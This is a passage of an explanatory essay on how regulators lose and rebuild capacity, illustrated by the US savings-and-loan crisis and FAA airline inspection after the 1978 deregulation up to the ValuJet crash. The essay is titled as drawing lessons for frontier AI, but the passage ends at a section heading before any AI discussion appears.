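# How governments rebuild regulatory capacity after deregulation, and what carries over to frontier AI

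## What regulatory capacity is and how it is lost

Regulatory capacity is the staff, skill, money, information and legal power that a regulator can use. A regulator is a public body that carries out laws governing firms and people, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Two regulators with nearly the same statute can do very different work if only one has enough trained people to inspect the firms it oversees.

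The question of how governments lose and regain regulatory capacity comes up most often after deregulation. From the 1970s, the United States, Britain and other rich countries loosened their controls on airlines, banks, telephones and energy. In several of these industries, regulators lost staff or authority while firms multiplied or took on new risks. Governments tried to rebuild that capacity after bank failures, a blackout, air crashes or an oil spill. Their methods and how long the results lasted varied considerably.

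### The five parts

Staff means the number of people working for a regulator, above all those who check firms, such as bank examiners and aviation and drilling inspectors. Skill means what those people know how to do, and it is harder to acquire. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, surveyed regulators on their environmental expertise. Its *Green capabilities of sector regulators* reports that only 30% had hired staff with such skills in the previous five years, and that some could not match private-sector wages.

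A regulator gets its money either from the legislature, through an annual appropriation, or from charges on the firms it oversees, known as levy funding. A levy can grow with the industry and spares the regulator a yearly budget fight, but it also ties the regulator's income to the firms it is supposed to discipline. *Capacity in regulation* (Lodge and Mennicken, 2017) points out that the stability of funding matters as well as its size, since a regulator can't plan a training program on money that may disappear the next year.

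Information covers both what a regulator can obtain from firms and how well it can interpret what it obtains. Legal power is the authority to demand, forbid and punish. Latvia, for example, had fire inspectors, but building owners could refuse to let them in. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* recounts that after a hostel fire killed nine people in 2021, legislators allowed officials to close a building whose owner had blocked them three times in a row.

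Lodge and Mennicken, who study regulation at the London School of Economics, also sort capacity by use: analyzing trends, running regulatory processes, monitoring and enforcing, and coordinating with other bodies. A regulator can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, an agency with excellent inspectors may have nobody who can analyze industry trends.

### Rules, supervision and enforcement

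Regulators use these resources for rulemaking, supervision and enforcement. Rulemaking means writing binding general rules, such as a requirement that every bank fund a minimum share of its loans with its shareholders' money. Supervision is continuing oversight of a particular firm by officials who can see its internal information and press for changes without a new rule. For example, an examiner might read a bank's loan files, decide that it has lent too much to one property developer, and get the managers to cut back, although no rule sets a limit. Enforcement means compelling or punishing a firm after a breach, for example by fining a bank or taking away its license.

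Rule-writing, supervision and enforcement depend on staff to different degrees. A small team of lawyers and economists can write a rule for a thousand banks, and the rule stays in force if the whole team resigns, but supervision stops when the examiners leave. Enforcement falls in between, because a fine needs only a few lawyers but someone must first find the breach.

Firms complicate regulation by reacting to it. *The Challenge of Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese, 2016) describes the regulator as a manager of other people's managers, and notes that those managers may follow the letter of a rule while evading its purpose, or try to escape detection altogether. Without monitoring, a rule therefore constrains firms less than its text implies.

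### Three ways to lose it

The most visible way for a government to lose regulatory capacity is to repeal the law behind it. When the US Congress decided that airlines should set their own fares, it also closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes, and the board's staff and legal powers went with it. This loss is usually intended when governments repeal economic regulation, which controls prices, routes and entry into a market, because they no longer need staff to do that work. By the 1970s many economists had concluded that economic regulation kept prices high and sheltered established firms.

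Safety regulation, by contrast, addresses harms that fall partly on people outside the transaction or that customers cannot judge, and more competition does not eliminate those harms. Lifting controls on prices and entry leaves the safety rules in place but adds to the work of applying them, because new firms enter and existing ones look for ways to cut costs. Safety oversight can therefore weaken even when every safety rule stays in force, as happened with US airlines after 1978, when the number of carriers grew.

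The word "deregulation" can be misleading. In *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996), which compares telecommunications and finance in Britain and Japan, the political scientist Steven Vogel argues that the deregulation revolution of the 1980s and 1990s never happened. He argues that governments freed markets and wrote more rules at the same time, each country in its own way, and that officials drove the process far more than private interest groups did. For example, a government that wants newcomers to compete with an old telephone monopoly has to make the monopoly share its lines, which takes rules about access, price and quality.

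Vogel's claim is about rules, though, and adding rules does not add people to apply them. The slower kind of loss happens when staff and budgets shrink or stay flat while the industry grows, and it can happen without a vote to relax any rule. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors for 50 firms, and some years later has 80 inspectors for 100 firms. Its headcount has fallen by 20%, but the number of inspectors per firm has fallen by 60%, from 2 to 0.8.

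Governments sometimes reduce regulatory capacity deliberately. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, distinguish "substantive" deregulation, the repeal or weakening of particular rules, from "structural" deregulation, in which a president erodes an agency's staff, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. Their examples include leaving posts empty, moving resources elsewhere, sidelining experts and loading an agency with busywork. They treat the first Trump administration as the most extreme recent case, but find the same methods under Nixon and Reagan and expect presidents of any party to be able to use them. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, applied the argument to the second Trump administration within weeks of its start. Both papers are about deliberate erosion, but a regulator can also fall behind a growing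 industry without anyone intending it.

Finally, a regulator can lose capacity by handing its checks to the industry. Under delegation, company employees or private bodies carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, as when an engineer on a manufacturer's payroll approves a component for the government. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) goes further. It is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for stockbrokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Such arrangements are ordinary. Jackson and Roe (2009) observe in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* that either government or quasi-public bodies of this sort typically carry out the periodic inspection of brokers.

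Governments have decent reasons to let companies do some of the checking. Company engineers often know the product better than any official could, and the government saves money. Total regulatory capacity, public and private, may even rise. But officials who no longer do the checking may lose the skill to tell whether others are doing it well, leaving the government with legal power it has little ability to use.

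Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often acquire regulation and use it to keep competitors out. In a ProMarket essay, Vogel points out that Stigler's theory fits price and entry controls best. Banks lobbied for less regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, so Vogel proposes the term "deregulatory capture." Vogel also cites Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who argue that capture varies between industries and over time, and that researchers have to demonstrate it case by case. Their caution is useful because an underfunded regulator can look like a captured one. An agency that cannot afford its own analysts will rely on the industry's figures whether or not its officials sympathize with the industry.

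### Why rebuilding is slower than cutting

Part of the answer is legal, at least in the United States. An agency that wants to make or repeal a major rule must normally publish a draft, take public comment, and then defend the result in court. The Administrative Procedure Act sets this procedure but exempts matters of agency management and personnel. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that a president can hollow out an inspection office largely out of view and with little legal risk, while a successor who wants a stronger rule must go through public comment and the courts.

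Rehiring doesn't require a comment period either, but it runs into practical obstacles. Many regulators need approval from an outside body, such as a ministry, before they can hire. OECD figures show that this was true of 6 of 26 energy regulators and 5 of 16 communications regulators in member countries. The OECD adds that such a check need not reduce capacity and may keep hiring in line with the budget, although it also gives a government a quiet way to keep a regulator understaffed. Pay is another obstacle, because regulators of a complicated industry must compete with that industry for the people who understand it.

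Officials learn much of their craft on the job, according to *The benefits of a distinct regulatory capability framework*, published by ANZSOG, a school for public servants in Australia and New Zealand. New recruits therefore need time to become examiners. When experienced staff leave, an agency loses their knowledge of which firms' records deserve suspicion and what happened the last time somebody tried a given scheme. It also loses the people who would have trained their replacements, so an agency that hires in bulk after a collapse has many recruits and few people to teach them.

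Lodge and Mennicken argue that a hiring budget alone is not enough, because regulatory capacity is likely to develop only in a fairly stable political and legal climate. An agency has trouble building expertise when firms can get its decisions undone by appealing to ministers, or tie them up in court for years. Disasters bring money and new statutes, but the attention may not last long enough for recruits to become good at the work.

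### Measuring capacity

Observers can measure regulatory capacity by the resources that go into the regulator (inputs), what firms do (behavior), and what happens to the problem the regulator exists to solve (outcomes). Inputs are the easiest to find. They are also necessary to check, because a policy can be on the books with few resources behind it, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) notes.

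Jackson and Roe made the best-known case for measuring regulatory capacity by inputs. They compared securities regulators' staff relative to population and budgets relative to national income, and found that countries with better-resourced regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed domestic firms and more new share offerings. Earlier economists had scored regulators around the world on their formal legal powers, found little connection with the health of stock markets, and concluded that public enforcement hardly mattered, a view the World Bank adopted. However, the two established indices of formal powers did not correlate with each other.

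That study could not settle whether strong regulators help markets grow or rich markets pay for strong regulators, and Jackson and Roe thought both were happening. Fifteen years later, in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jackson and Jeffery Zhang reported that researchers with better data and methods had since shown that enforcement does strengthen markets. Jackson had taken a side in this debate, but some of the later work uses a different approach. In *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (2014), Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann followed only the SEC, from just after the Second World War to 2010, and found that increases in its resources improved firms' compliance.

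A headcount is still not enough to measure regulatory capacity. It means little without the number and size of the firms, as the hypothetical inspectors above show. It also leaves out who the staff are. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* describes how, after one US savings-and-loan regulator moved its office in the 1980s, the staff who stayed were mostly low-level administrators.

A headcount also misses legal power and reputation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter examines both in *Reputation and Power* (2007), a study of the FDA. No prescription drug can go on sale in the United States until the FDA has declared it safe and effective, whereas most regulators can act only once a product is on the market. Carpenter argues that this veto gives the FDA, which has fewer resources than most other government agencies, far more influence over drug companies and medical research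 than its size would suggest. The agency's reputation adds to that influence. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by several audiences at once. Companies that believe the FDA is competent and vigilant adjust their behavior before any official intervenes. A reputation can also fade, as Carpenter thought the FDA's had.

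Jackson and Roe compare securities regulators that do broadly similar jobs but differ in staff and money, while Carpenter compares agencies with very different powers. This is why they seem to disagree about whether resources or legal powers matter more. Staff counts are most informative for comparing one regulator over time, or several that do the same work, and much less informative across industries.

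Measures of firms' behavior are more relevant but easy to misread. Fines may rise because regulators are more vigilant or because firms are committing more violations. Coglianese, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, recommends measuring the ultimate problem wherever possible, such as deaths, spills or failed banks, and choosing a research design that can show whether the regulation caused the change. But the worst outcomes are rare, so ten years without a disaster may be due to good inspectors or luck. Because firms make the decisions that lead to accidents, Coglianese compares regulators to parents, who can influence but not control how their children turn out.

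Comparing similar firms under the same rules but with different amounts of oversight can show what oversight does, but such cases are rare. One occurred among US savings and loans, which took deposits and made home mortgages. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) found that savings and loans that lost their supervisors took far more risk than others under identical regulations, and that the extra risk-taking stopped once examiners arrived from elsewhere.

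## Savings and loans: examiners lost and restored, 1983–1991

In 1980 about 4,000 savings and loans, or thrifts, had federal deposit insurance, and the industry held roughly half of all US mortgages. The government capped the interest that thrifts could pay on deposits, and they lent at a somewhat higher rate, usually fixed for the life of the mortgage. While interest rates held steady, the business was dull and safe, and overseeing it took little skill.

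When interest rates soared in the late 1970s, savers moved their money into funds that paid market rates. Thrifts that paid more to keep their depositors still collected the old, low rates on their mortgages. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, puts the industry's losses at more than $4 billion in each of 1981 and 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts owed more than their tangible assets were worth. A national commission later estimated that closing them would have cost about $25 billion. The separate government fund that insured thrift deposits held $6.3 billion, so most of the insolvent thrifts stayed open.

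### What the 1980 and 1982 laws allowed

Congress hoped that more freedom would let thrifts earn their way out of trouble. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began phasing out the caps on deposit rates and let federally chartered thrifts lend to developers for land and construction. It also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, a chapter of the FDIC's history, recounts that House and Senate negotiators settled on the higher figure late at night, although adjusting the old limit for inflation would have produced about $60,000.

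The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 removed the limit on how much a thrift could lend against a property's value, so thrifts could finance a developer's entire project. It also let federally chartered thrifts put up to 40% of their assets into commercial real estate loans.

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the agency that chartered, regulated and insured thrifts, loosened its own rules at the same time. It cut the minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before the insurer pays, from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. It also dropped a rule requiring federal thrifts to have at least 400 shareholders, and kept an old provision that gave new thrifts 20 years to reach the full capital requirement. One person could therefore put in $2 million and, by the end of the first year, run a thrift with $1.3 billion in assets.

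Many thrifts had state charters, and some states went further than Congress in deregulating them. From 1983, California let its thrifts invest in real estate without limit. By then its supervisory staff had shrunk from 178 to 44 in five years, because many of the state's largest thrifts had switched to federal charters.

### Why deposit insurance made weak oversight costly

Suppose a thrift has $100 million in deposits and $1 million of its owners' money, and it lends to risky property developers. If the projects succeed, the owners keep the profit. If the loans lose $20 million, the owners lose $1 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $19 million. Depositors have no reason to object, because they get their money back either way. This problem, which economists call moral hazard, is worst when a thrift is already insolvent, because its owners have nothing left to lose and a big gamble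 might save them.

Because deposits were insured, depositors had little reason to pull their money out of reckless thrifts, so examiners and supervisors were almost the only people who could stop those thrifts. Thrift assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Empire Savings, in the Dallas suburb of Mesquite, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years by paying high rates for large deposits. It failed in March 1984.

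The new loans were also easy to misread. A thrift that lent a builder $1 million for two years could add its $40,000 fee and all $240,000 of interest to the loan, then pay itself out of the proceeds. The books showed a profitable loan with every payment up to date, even if the builder never sold a house, so only someone who could judge the project could recognize the danger.

The Bank Board's examiners mostly checked whether thrifts had followed the rules. Until 1987 they had no authority to classify loans by the likelihood of repayment or to make a thrift set aside money for losses promptly. Kandrac and Schlusche trace this limited role to lobbying by the industry's trade association, which blamed overzealous examiners for many failures in the Great Depression. Separate supervisors had the power to put pressure on a thrift's managers, and they worked for 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks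 that the thrifts owned.

Examiners and supervisors distrusted each other, and an examiner's report could take months to reach the supervisor. Low pay made things worse. In 1984 the average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the Bank Board's experienced examiners.

### The move to Dallas

In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texans had campaigned for the move since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked it until their influence declined. The bank's president had warned that supervisors had unusual skills and that he needed to keep them. But the move was hasty and the relocation packages were small, and 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned, including their chief. Those who stayed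 included only two field agents, who covered almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the crisis, the normal limit was three thrifts per supervisor.

Recruitment was slow. At the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff cuts as part of the Reagan administration's push for smaller government, and the district needed an exemption to hire more examiners. The examiners, who worked for Washington, had not left in such numbers, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, according to Kandrac and Schlusche, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days.

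Researchers can learn from this episode because the district lost its supervisors for reasons unrelated to how its thrifts were behaving. Regulators normally send more examiners to riskier banks, which makes examiners look as if they cause trouble. Kandrac and Schlusche, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with those in the rest of the continental United States, from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They chose federally chartered thrifts because these all followed the same rules.

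The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at other thrifts from the change at the district's thrifts to remove lasting differences between the groups and nationwide trends. Risky real estate investments had followed the same trend in both groups during the year before the move. Afterward they jumped in the district and stayed nearly flat elsewhere. The effect averaged 3.5 to 5 percentage points of total assets and had grown to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital looked slightly better than other thrifts', but only because they relied more on accounting devices. Without those, their capital was about one percentage point of assets lower, at a time when tangible capital across the industry averaged less than 1%.

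Texas and Louisiana had an oil boom and bust in these years, which could have produced the same pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared thrifts in Arkansas with thrifts in neighboring Missouri, two states with little oil, and found the same effect. Leaving out Texas barely changed the results. They also found no rise in risky lending at commercial banks in the district that resembled the thrifts but had different supervisors. This is the most persuasive check, because those banks faced the same local economy.

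The extra risk raised the odds of failure by an estimated 30%, leading to about 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the insurance fund. The final version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes the high cost of the district's failures to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts and to the larger share of bad assets the insurer had to take over.

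The effect on risk-taking is better established than the figure of 24 failures. Kandrac and Schlusche call that calculation naive, and it appears to cover far more thrifts than they compared. They estimate that the probability of failure rose by 5 percentage points, which for 170 thrifts would mean eight or nine failures. For 24 failures, nearly 500 thrifts would have to have responded in the same way, including the state-chartered ones. Those thrifts followed different rules, and the Dallas bank's former president told a Texas task force that they made up 95% of the state's problem institutions.

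The study also measures a near-total loss of supervisors just after thrifts had gained new powers, so it does not show what a 10% change in staffing would do in quieter times. Earlier research found no link between the number of bank examiners and how lenient they were.

### The surge of 1986

At the start of 1986 the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, called in the presidents of the other eleven regional banks and secured about 250 of their supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work in the Dallas district. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, and many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% from the previous year. Staff sought to replace managers, asked for thrifts to be liquidated and sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

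The visitors knew nothing about the local thrifts, yet their arrival was enough to stop the extra risk-taking. This suggests that a regulator can quickly restore some of the deterrent effect of supervision if it can borrow trained people. Building up permanent staff took longer. In 1985 the Bank Board had moved its examiners onto the payroll of the regional banks, where federal limits on pay and hiring did not apply, but this meant that examiners worked for banks owned by the firms they examined. As a result of the move, the number of examiners and supervisors rose from 1,063 in June 1985 to 2,068 in June 1988, according to *Thrift Failures* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

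By 1986, however, the bad loans were already on the books. The Dallas bank's former president said that 98% of the problems in Texas dated from 1982 to 1985. Federal regulators testified that 40 of the state's weak thrifts were, on average, insolvent by the end of 1984, well before oil prices fell steeply in 1986. Examiners who arrive after the money is gone can stop new lending and identify the losses, but they cannot recover most of the money.

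Supervisors did not always act on the problems examiners found. GAO studied 26 failed thrifts that accounted for more than half of the insurance fund's estimated losses from failures between January 1985 and September 1987. Examiners had documented serious problems at these thrifts over long periods, in some cases five years or more. Supervisors had obtained 36 written promises of improvement from 22 of them, and 11 of the 22 broke their promises. The Bank Board took formal enforcement action against only 9 of the 26. GAO chose these cases for their size, so they do not represent all failures. It also looked at 26 solvent thrifts, several in the same weak regional economies. Those had violations too, usually milder ones, and their managers generally fixed what examiners pointed out.

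### The politics of staffing and closures

The Bank Board was funded by the thrifts it regulated, but this did not protect its staffing, because the White House budget office monitored its spending closely and Congress still had to approve its budget. In the early 1980s the administration's economic policy council, led by the Treasury secretary, also opposed spending cash to close insolvent thrifts, because that would have increased the federal deficit. The council preferred to let these thrifts count various paper items as capital. This made it harder for the Bank Board to act against weak thrifts, since it judged them by accounts that included those items. The Bank Board also had only about five enforcement lawyers through 1984 and avoided cases that a thrift might contest.

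Thrift owners had influential allies. The Texas Observer (1987) reported that Jim Wright, a Texas Democrat who became Speaker of the House in 1987, telephoned Gray in September 1986 on behalf of a Dallas property investor trying to renegotiate loans from a government-managed thrift. Wright also called about Vernon Savings, whose owner had entertained members of Congress on a yacht, according to The Texas Observer (1989). Charles Keating, whose Lincoln Savings became the costliest failure, recruited prominent politicians and the economist Alan Greenspan to help prevent tighter rules, according to the ABA Journal's *July 8, 1993*.

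In 1987 the Treasury wanted at least $15 billion for the insurance fund, but industry lobbyists pressed for much less, The Texas Observer reported. Congress authorized about $10.8 billion and allowed the fund to borrow no more than $3.75 billion of it in any year. Meanwhile insolvent thrifts kept bidding for deposits. The Governor's Task Force on the Savings and Loan Industry, in its *Report to the Honorable William P. Clements, Jr* (1988), counted 80 Texas thrifts run by government-appointed managers, with combined losses of about $4.5 billion a year. Regulators controlled these thrifts and knew what was wrong with them, but lacked the money to close them.

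The FDIC insured mutual savings banks, which, like the thrifts, had lost heavily when interest rates rose. It had enough money to close failing ones and restricted the rest more tightly, and they cost far less than the thrifts did. In giving this account, the FDIC is partly judging a rival agency, but the difference in the two agencies' reserves is documented.

### The 1989 law

In February 1989, weeks after taking office, President George H. W. Bush proposed a plan to close the insolvent thrifts. The Philadelphia Fed's *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990) reports that the insurance fund had a $75 billion deficit by then. Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act that August.

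The law abolished the Bank Board and its insurance fund. A new Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), inside the Treasury Department, took over regulation and supervision, while the FDIC took over deposit insurance. This ended an arrangement GAO had criticized, in which one system promoted, financed and policed thrifts. A temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, received public money to take over insolvent thrifts and sell their assets. It had dealt with 747 thrifts by the end of 1995.

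The law also required thrifts to hold at least as much capital as national banks, limited how much they could lend to one borrower and allowed much larger fines. It phased out an accounting item called supervisory goodwill, which the Bank Board had let healthy thrifts count as capital when they took over insolvent ones. Some of those thrifts sued the government for breaking its promise, and the Supreme Court ruled for three of them in 1996. The cleanup cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion.

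### Prompt corrective action

Banks were also failing in large numbers, and by 1991 their insurance fund needed rescuing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 let the FDIC borrow $30 billion from the Treasury, up from $5 billion, and required an on-site examination of most banks and thrifts every year. It also reduced regulators' freedom to delay action. Under prompt corrective action, regulators sort institutions into five categories by capital and must take harsher steps as an institution falls to a lower category. Regulators set the levels below in 1992. Total capital is measured against risk-weighted assets, which count safe holdings such as government bonds at less than their full value.

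| Category | Core capital, % of assets | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5 or more | 10 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4 or more | 8 or more | Bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4 | Below 8 | Bank must submit a plan to restore capital; regulator limits its growth and must approve new branches and acquisitions; no brokered deposits |
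| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3 | Below 6 | Regulator must also impose further measures, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or new management; bank needs approval for executive bonuses and raises |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Not used | Regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it documents that another course would protect the insurance fund better |

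A bank has to meet every measure to stay in the top two categories. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in core capital, or 6%. If it writes off $35 million in bad loans, it has $25 million left against $965 million in assets, or 2.6%, and drops from the top category to the fourth. Another $10 million of losses takes it to 1.6%, and the 90 days begin. Closing it at that point should leave some of the owners' money to cover the costs.

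The rule depends on the bank recording its losses, though. If managers insist that the loans are good and no examiner overrules them, the ratio stays at 6% and the rule requires no action. Prompt corrective action therefore limits a regulator's discretion to delay, but examiners still have to judge what the loans are worth.

### How the triggers performed

Bank failures became rare from the mid-1990s, but the economy was growing and new capital standards had arrived at about the same time, so those years are weak evidence of how well the triggers worked. The financial crisis was a much harder test, and 322 insured banks and thrifts failed from 2008 to 2010.

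GAO reviewed the rule in 2011 and found that it had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that came under the rule for lack of capital and then failed in this period cost the fund money, and these losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that had never come under it. The main reason was that by the time a bank has recorded enough losses to cross a capital threshold, its remaining loans may be worth far less than their book value. Regulators could have acted earlier on other signs but did not do so consistently. They told GAO the rule still helped by pushing banks to raise capital and making closures more orderly. This is plausible, and GAO's comparison covers only failed banks, so it misses any that the rule saved.

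Regulators could also keep a bank above a capital threshold. IndyMac, a large California thrift, received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008. According to the Treasury's inspector general, the OTS let IndyMac count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the thrift in the top capital category and let it avoid limits on brokered deposits. IndyMac failed that July and cost the FDIC more than $10 billion.

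The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised both IndyMac and Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual's failure was the largest of any bank in US history. The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and it could lose them to other regulators if they changed charters. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, and the bank regulators took over its work the following year. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, used the change as another natural experiment. They found that the new supervisors were stricter with former OTS institutions, which then increased their small business lending by roughly 10% on average. The increase was concentrated in institutions with plenty of capital, and especially in those that changed how they were managed after the switch.

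## Airline inspection after the 1978 deregulation

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of domestic fares and routes over about four years. It also opened the industry to new airlines, because instead of persuading the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed another carrier, they now had to show only that they were fit to fly.

Congress left the safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still wrote them and checked that airlines obeyed. The FAA examines a new airline's whole operation before granting it a certificate to fly, then inspects it periodically. Each airline has three principal inspectors, one for flight operations, one for maintenance and one for avionics, the aircraft's electronics. Other FAA offices help them wherever the airline flies.

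Some members of Congress worried in 1978 that the FAA would have too few inspectors for a larger and more competitive industry, so the Airline Deregulation Act required the agency to assess its staffing needs every year and report them.

### Fewer inspectors for more airlines

About 250 scheduled airlines flew 3,640 aircraft in 1978, and by 1985 about 325 flew 4,470. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987), the FAA responded to budget pressure by cutting its inspector positions from 1,748 in 1981 to 1,494 in 1983, a drop of about 15%. In November 1983 the FAA's head told Congress that better equipment and fewer offices would allow the agency to cut another 77 positions. The transportation secretary reversed course three months later.

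By 1985 the FAA had 1,610 positions, slightly more than in 1978, so the number of inspectors per airline had fallen by only about a fifth. The way inspectors spent their time did more damage. Every new airline needed a certificate, and local managers, under pressure from the industry, put those applications first, even though the FAA's official priorities had ranked inspecting existing airlines above certifying new ones since 1977. The Associated Press reported in *FAA Airline Safety Inspections Inadequate, GAO Report Says* that inspectors at five district offices in 1985 spent about 80% of their time on certification and other work besides inspections.

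FAA headquarters could not see this happening because it did not collect data on which inspections its offices carried out or what they found. It also had no way to work out how many inspectors it needed, although Congress had asked for a yearly assessment. The FAA had issued a staffing standard in 1975, soon discarded it as unrealistic and did not replace it until January 1985.

GAO sampled 92 airlines and checked whether each had received 28 types of inspection that FAA officials considered critical. In fiscal 1984, inspectors carried out about half of these inspections, and no airline received all 28. At 54 airlines, nobody inspected avionics at the main base.

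That spring the FAA ran a special program that checked 327 airlines and examined 43 of them in depth. It picked the 43 because they looked troubled, so they do not represent the industry. Inspectors found 1,361 problems at the 43, and an FAA task force attributed 917 of these to the agency's own inadequate routine surveillance. The FAA suspended or revoked certificates, grounded aircraft or restricted flying at 11 airlines.

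### Recruits the agency could not absorb

The FAA then took several steps to rebuild its inspection capacity. In October 1985 it listed 41 types of inspection that its offices had to perform, usually one of each per airline per year. It used a new staffing standard to support a request for 365 more positions, which would bring the total to 1,975 by the end of fiscal 1987. It also began sending special teams to inspect selected airlines.

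The minimum was crude because it required one inspection of each type for every airline, whether it had hundreds of jets or a handful, and whatever its safety record. Special teams also took up inspectors' time, and in 1986 the FAA cut the number of airlines they would visit that year from 44 to 17 to free inspectors for the new minimum.

Hiring was the harder problem. To reach 1,975 positions and replace people who left, the FAA had to recruit more than 700 inspectors in two years, about 37% of its inspection force. The agency estimated that a recruit needed two to four years to become fully effective, and experienced inspectors had to train recruits while carrying heavy workloads. In many offices, on-the-job training meant reading rules and handbooks unsupervised. GAO examined the records of 17 maintenance and avionics inspectors at two offices and found that none had received all the FAA's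 mandatory training.

The FAA also did not plan to finish its new hiring qualifications, training courses and handbooks until 1988, after most of the recruits had arrived. GAO's *S. 2417 and the Status of FAA's Controller and Inspector Work Forces* (1986) describes an agency that was "not managerially prepared to absorb the increase." The examiners who went to Dallas in 1986 could start work at once because other thrift regulators had already trained them, but the FAA had no comparable reserve of trained inspectors.

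More staff did not quickly produce enough inspections. GAO reported in 1991 that inspectors had spent 23% of their time on inspections in the previous fiscal year, rather than the required 36%. The FAA had not done at least one required annual inspection at 1,306 of about 3,600 airlines. All but 31 of these were air taxis, which are small operators of unscheduled flights, so the FAA was inspecting the larger airlines much better than the 1984 sample suggests. But air taxis had an accident rate 16 times that of the major airlines.

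GAO eventually marked all its 1987 recommendations as implemented, including one that the FAA build its new inspection guidance into its staffing standard. According to the GAO record, the FAA had not yet done so but considered the matter closed.

### ValuJet

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet, a low-fare airline, had grown very fast since the FAA certified it in 1993. The fire began in boxes of chemical oxygen generators, canisters that feed passengers' emergency masks and get very hot when they go off. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and sent them as cargo without safety caps.

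The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed SabreTech, ValuJet and the FAA for the crash. It criticized the FAA partly for not requiring smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in this type of cargo hold. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the board had urged the FAA to require them in 1988, after an earlier fire, but the FAA decided that they would cost more than they were worth. The board concluded that with this equipment the flight would probably not have crashed.

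The board also criticized the FAA's inspections. ValuJet contracted out its heavy maintenance, and the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline never completed an inspection of SabreTech's Miami facility. He went there once with ValuJet's auditors, three months before the crash, and left after a few hours. Another FAA inspector was responsible for SabreTech, along with 30 other certificate holders.

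According to the NTSB's *ValuJet 592 Accident Report*, the manager of the FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors to keep up with ValuJet's growth. His superiors refused because a staffing model, which did not allow for an airline growing rapidly, indicated that his office needed no more inspectors and might be overstaffed. The FAA now had the staffing standard it had lacked in 1983, but used it to refuse a request that turned out to be justified.

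The Atlanta inspectors noticed trouble at ValuJet and gave it extra attention at the expense of other airlines. In February 1996 they halted its growth. A headquarters report that month recommended that the FAA consider making ValuJet qualify for its certificate again, but the FAA had not done so by the time of the crash. Three days after the crash, the FAA's head, David Hinson, told senators that there was "no grey area" in airline safety, FlightGlobal reported, and the next day he ordered a 30-day investigation. Inspectors then rode on every ValuJet flight and found "system-wide deficiencies" in its maintenance, according to The Independent. The airline stopped flying five weeks after the crash, in what was officially a voluntary shutdown.

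### Checking an airline's own safety system

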